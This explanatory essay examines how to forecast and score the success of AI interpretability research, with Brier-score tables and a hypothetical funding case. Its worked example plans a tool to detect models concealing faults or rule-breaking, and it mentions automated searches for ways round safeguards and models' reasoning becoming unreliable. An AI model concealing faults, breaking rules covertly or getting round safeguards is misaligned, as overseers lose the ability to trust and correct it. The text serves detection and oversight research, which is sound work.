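Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to find out how it produces its answers. Lindsey says Anthropic's team originally aimed to fully understand the network's mechanisms, by breaking it into parts that people can understand and describing how they work together. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could help set limits on the errors a model might make. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what full success might allow, such as turning down the parts of a model that produce deception, or watching for deception while the model is in use.

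Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how opinion of the field has swung. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but this was wrong. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons matched concepts much better, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on very simple models were failing on real ones. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and for practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

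Two leading teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents had also favoured applied work in early 2025, ranking applying interpretability methods 13th and analysing features and circuits 60th.

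These decisions are only weak evidence that the original aim was unachievable, because a team can reasonably set aside an achievable goal that would take too long. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account has proven difficult, but most of his reasons concern urgency. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now, and their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide.

Seven weeks before the announcement, the researcher Nick Cammarata had become much more optimistic about understanding networks. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In October 2026, using modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee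 a complete picture. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns that Cammarata's early and late percentages aren't directly comparable. He also reports that some OpenAI staff called the result historic, while one observer noted that interpretability researchers mostly thought it was fine.

With a sample of 500, chance alone could shift the 70% figure by about four percentage points, and a different definition of "one main meaning" could shift it much further. A panel's odds would also have depended heavily on the month it was surveyed and on whether its members worked in the field.

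Suppose that in 2023 Grace gave interpretability a 60% chance of success by December 2026 and Henry gave it 10%. Their Brier scores would depend on what the organisers meant by success.

| Definition of success | Outcome | Grace (60%) | Henry (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full account of how a leading model's parts produce its behaviour | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Most neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning | Yes, if Cammarata's estimate holds up | 0.16 | 0.81 |
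| A leading developer uses interpretability evidence in its safety assessments | Yes | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Henry wins easily by the original aim but loses badly by the other two definitions. If the organisers had left "success" undefined, they could have chosen the winner afterwards. Without a deadline, Henry could never have won, because someone might still produce a full account.

The organisers also have to decide in advance how to score a forecast if the team drops its goal. Say experts give ten programmes a 50% chance each. Two succeed, three fail and five drop their goals. The success rate is 40% if the organisers leave out those five, and 20% if they count them as failures. Leaving them out makes optimistic forecasts look more accurate than they should if teams tend to drop the goals that are going badly. Counting them as failures is unfair to forecasters who assumed that the work would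 continue.

Anthropic has had a milder version of this problem with its own safety goals, which have target dates and, in many cases, confidence levels expressed in words. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company had "moderate confidence" that by 1 October 2026 its alignment assessments would use interpretability to learn something meaningful beyond what behavioural tests showed. On 19 October it retired the broader goal that included this one. It reported that all its recent safety reports on new models included interpretability evidence, but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It didn't say whether it had met the interpretability part, and the wording sets no threshold that an outsider could use to judge.

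The company had the same "moderate confidence" that it would reach a more measurable goal, which was to develop an internal method that matched or beat all the participants in its public bounty programme at finding ways round its safeguards. It finished almost three months early. In 24 comparisons, the automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once, taking one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. A strict judge might still object that the comparison used only the biological safeguards, when the goal covered chemical weapons as well.

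*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also by Mowshowitz, points out that goals like these are plans the company can change at any time, not commitments. The public log of changes is still useful for checking safety forecasts, and would be much more useful if "moderate confidence" were replaced with a percentage.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder is considering a two-year programme, starting in January 2027, to build a tool that detects when a model is concealing something. The programme could extend the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. One network turns a model's internal activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Even so, AI agents that could use the method did better than those that couldn't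 at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The funder and the panel agree on three milestones:

- **By the end of 2027,** an outside team builds 30 models with secret faults. Agents using the tool find at least 24 of the faults, and at least six more than the same agents find without it.
- **By the end of June 2028,** the method gets the same result on versions of a model that came out after the first test and scores higher on a capability index named in advance.
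- **By the end of 2028,** outsiders plant concealed rule-breaking in an AI company's everyday agent work. The tool catches at least 90% of it, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 harmless tasks.

The first test uses 30 models because a smaller test would be too easy to pass by luck. If the tool finds only 60% of such faults on average, it has a 17% chance of finding at least eight out of ten, but only a 2% chance of finding at least 24 out of 30. Keeping the faults secret stops the team from tuning the tool to them. Planted faults may still differ from those that arise on their own, and no milestone can show that the tool will work on models nobody has built yet.

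The hypothetical panel considers two budgets, $10 million (the sum in O'Brien and colleagues' survey) and $40 million. No real panel has judged this programme, so the odds below are invented to show the method. Each applies only if the tool has passed the earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Odds at $10 million | Odds at $40 million | Past evidence for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds planted faults | 70% | 80% | Some: an existing tool did well on a similar test |
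| Works on a stronger model | 50% | 60% | Weak and mixed: earlier methods failed on real models, but Cammarata reports that large modern ones are readable |
| Works in everyday use | 40% | 50% | Very little |
| All three | 14% | 24% | None for the effect of the larger budget |

The extra $30 million appears to add ten percentage points, but that figure has the least support. The tractability ratings do not cover funding of $40 million, and the surveys of energy experts were about technologies whose costs fall gradually.

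The funder could use experts' past errors to correct the odds, but it would be hard to know whether to raise or lower them. Leaders of clinical trials gave their own trials an average 60% chance of showing a benefit, and 43% of the trials did. Shrinking each of the panel's answers in the same proportion would lower the totals from 14% and 24% to about 5% and 9%. The record on AI breakthroughs suggests raising the odds instead, at least for the first milestone, where a computer can check the agents' answers. Neither record includes a safety programme, so it's better to show the panel both records and let its members revise their answers than to apply a formula.

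There may also be too few researchers available to hire with the larger budget. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, $40 million pays for 40 researchers for two years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability. The programme would probably have to recruit many of its researchers from other safety teams, so the field would gain less than the table implies.

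Those other teams might also succeed on their own. If the panel gives a 10% chance that somebody will pass all three tests without the funder's money, and the table's odds count success by anyone, the smaller budget adds only four percentage points and the larger one adds 14. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work on closely related problems, so this third question, whether somebody would succeed anyway, could change the decision more than refining the odds for any single milestone.

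### Are rough odds better than none?

The case for stating the odds is that the funder has to act on some view of them anyway. If $10 million adds four percentage points to the chance of success, the programme is worth funding when success is worth more than $250 million. Success is worth that much if the resulting tool lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster, the threshold in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, by 2.5 percentage points. If the programme adds only one point, the tool has to lower the chance of disaster by ten points to justify the funding. This calculation can't be made from a promise score of 17.5, and it lets somebody who disagrees say which figure is wrong and why.

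Critics can reply that numbers like these look like measurements and are soon repeated without their caveats. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* shows how this could happen. Its model uses assumed odds of catastrophe to calculate that doing more of one kind of safety work earlier would lower the risk by 0.53 to 8.54 percentage points. The second decimal place is meaningless because nobody can check whether a pause would reduce the risk to 40%, 30% or 60%. The paper treats 75% as the upper end of a range and repeats the analysis with 25%, but a reader who sees only the result won't know that.

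Funders may also prefer whatever is easiest to score. A yearly test suits a tool that finds planted faults better than it suits a full understanding of neural networks, even if that understanding would be worth far more. If specialists mean different things by a term such as "misaligned", as the members of the modelling project feared, averaging their answers hides the difference in meaning.

Most of these objections apply equally to a funder who relies on the word "promising". The exception is false precision, and the remedy is to show how uncertain the numbers are. If the odds for the second and third milestones could each be 20 percentage points too high or too low, the smaller budget's total could be anywhere from 4% to 29%, a range that includes the 24% given for the larger budget. The comparison between budgets may be more reliable than either total, because an expert who is too hopeful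 about one is probably too hopeful about both, but no one has tested it against actual outcomes.

The funder could therefore publish a single figure for the first milestone, ranges for the other two, and the experts' reasons for expecting more money to help. For the goal of a tool that works on much stronger models, it could ask the experts what evidence would change their minds, and record any odds they give as opinions that nobody can yet check.
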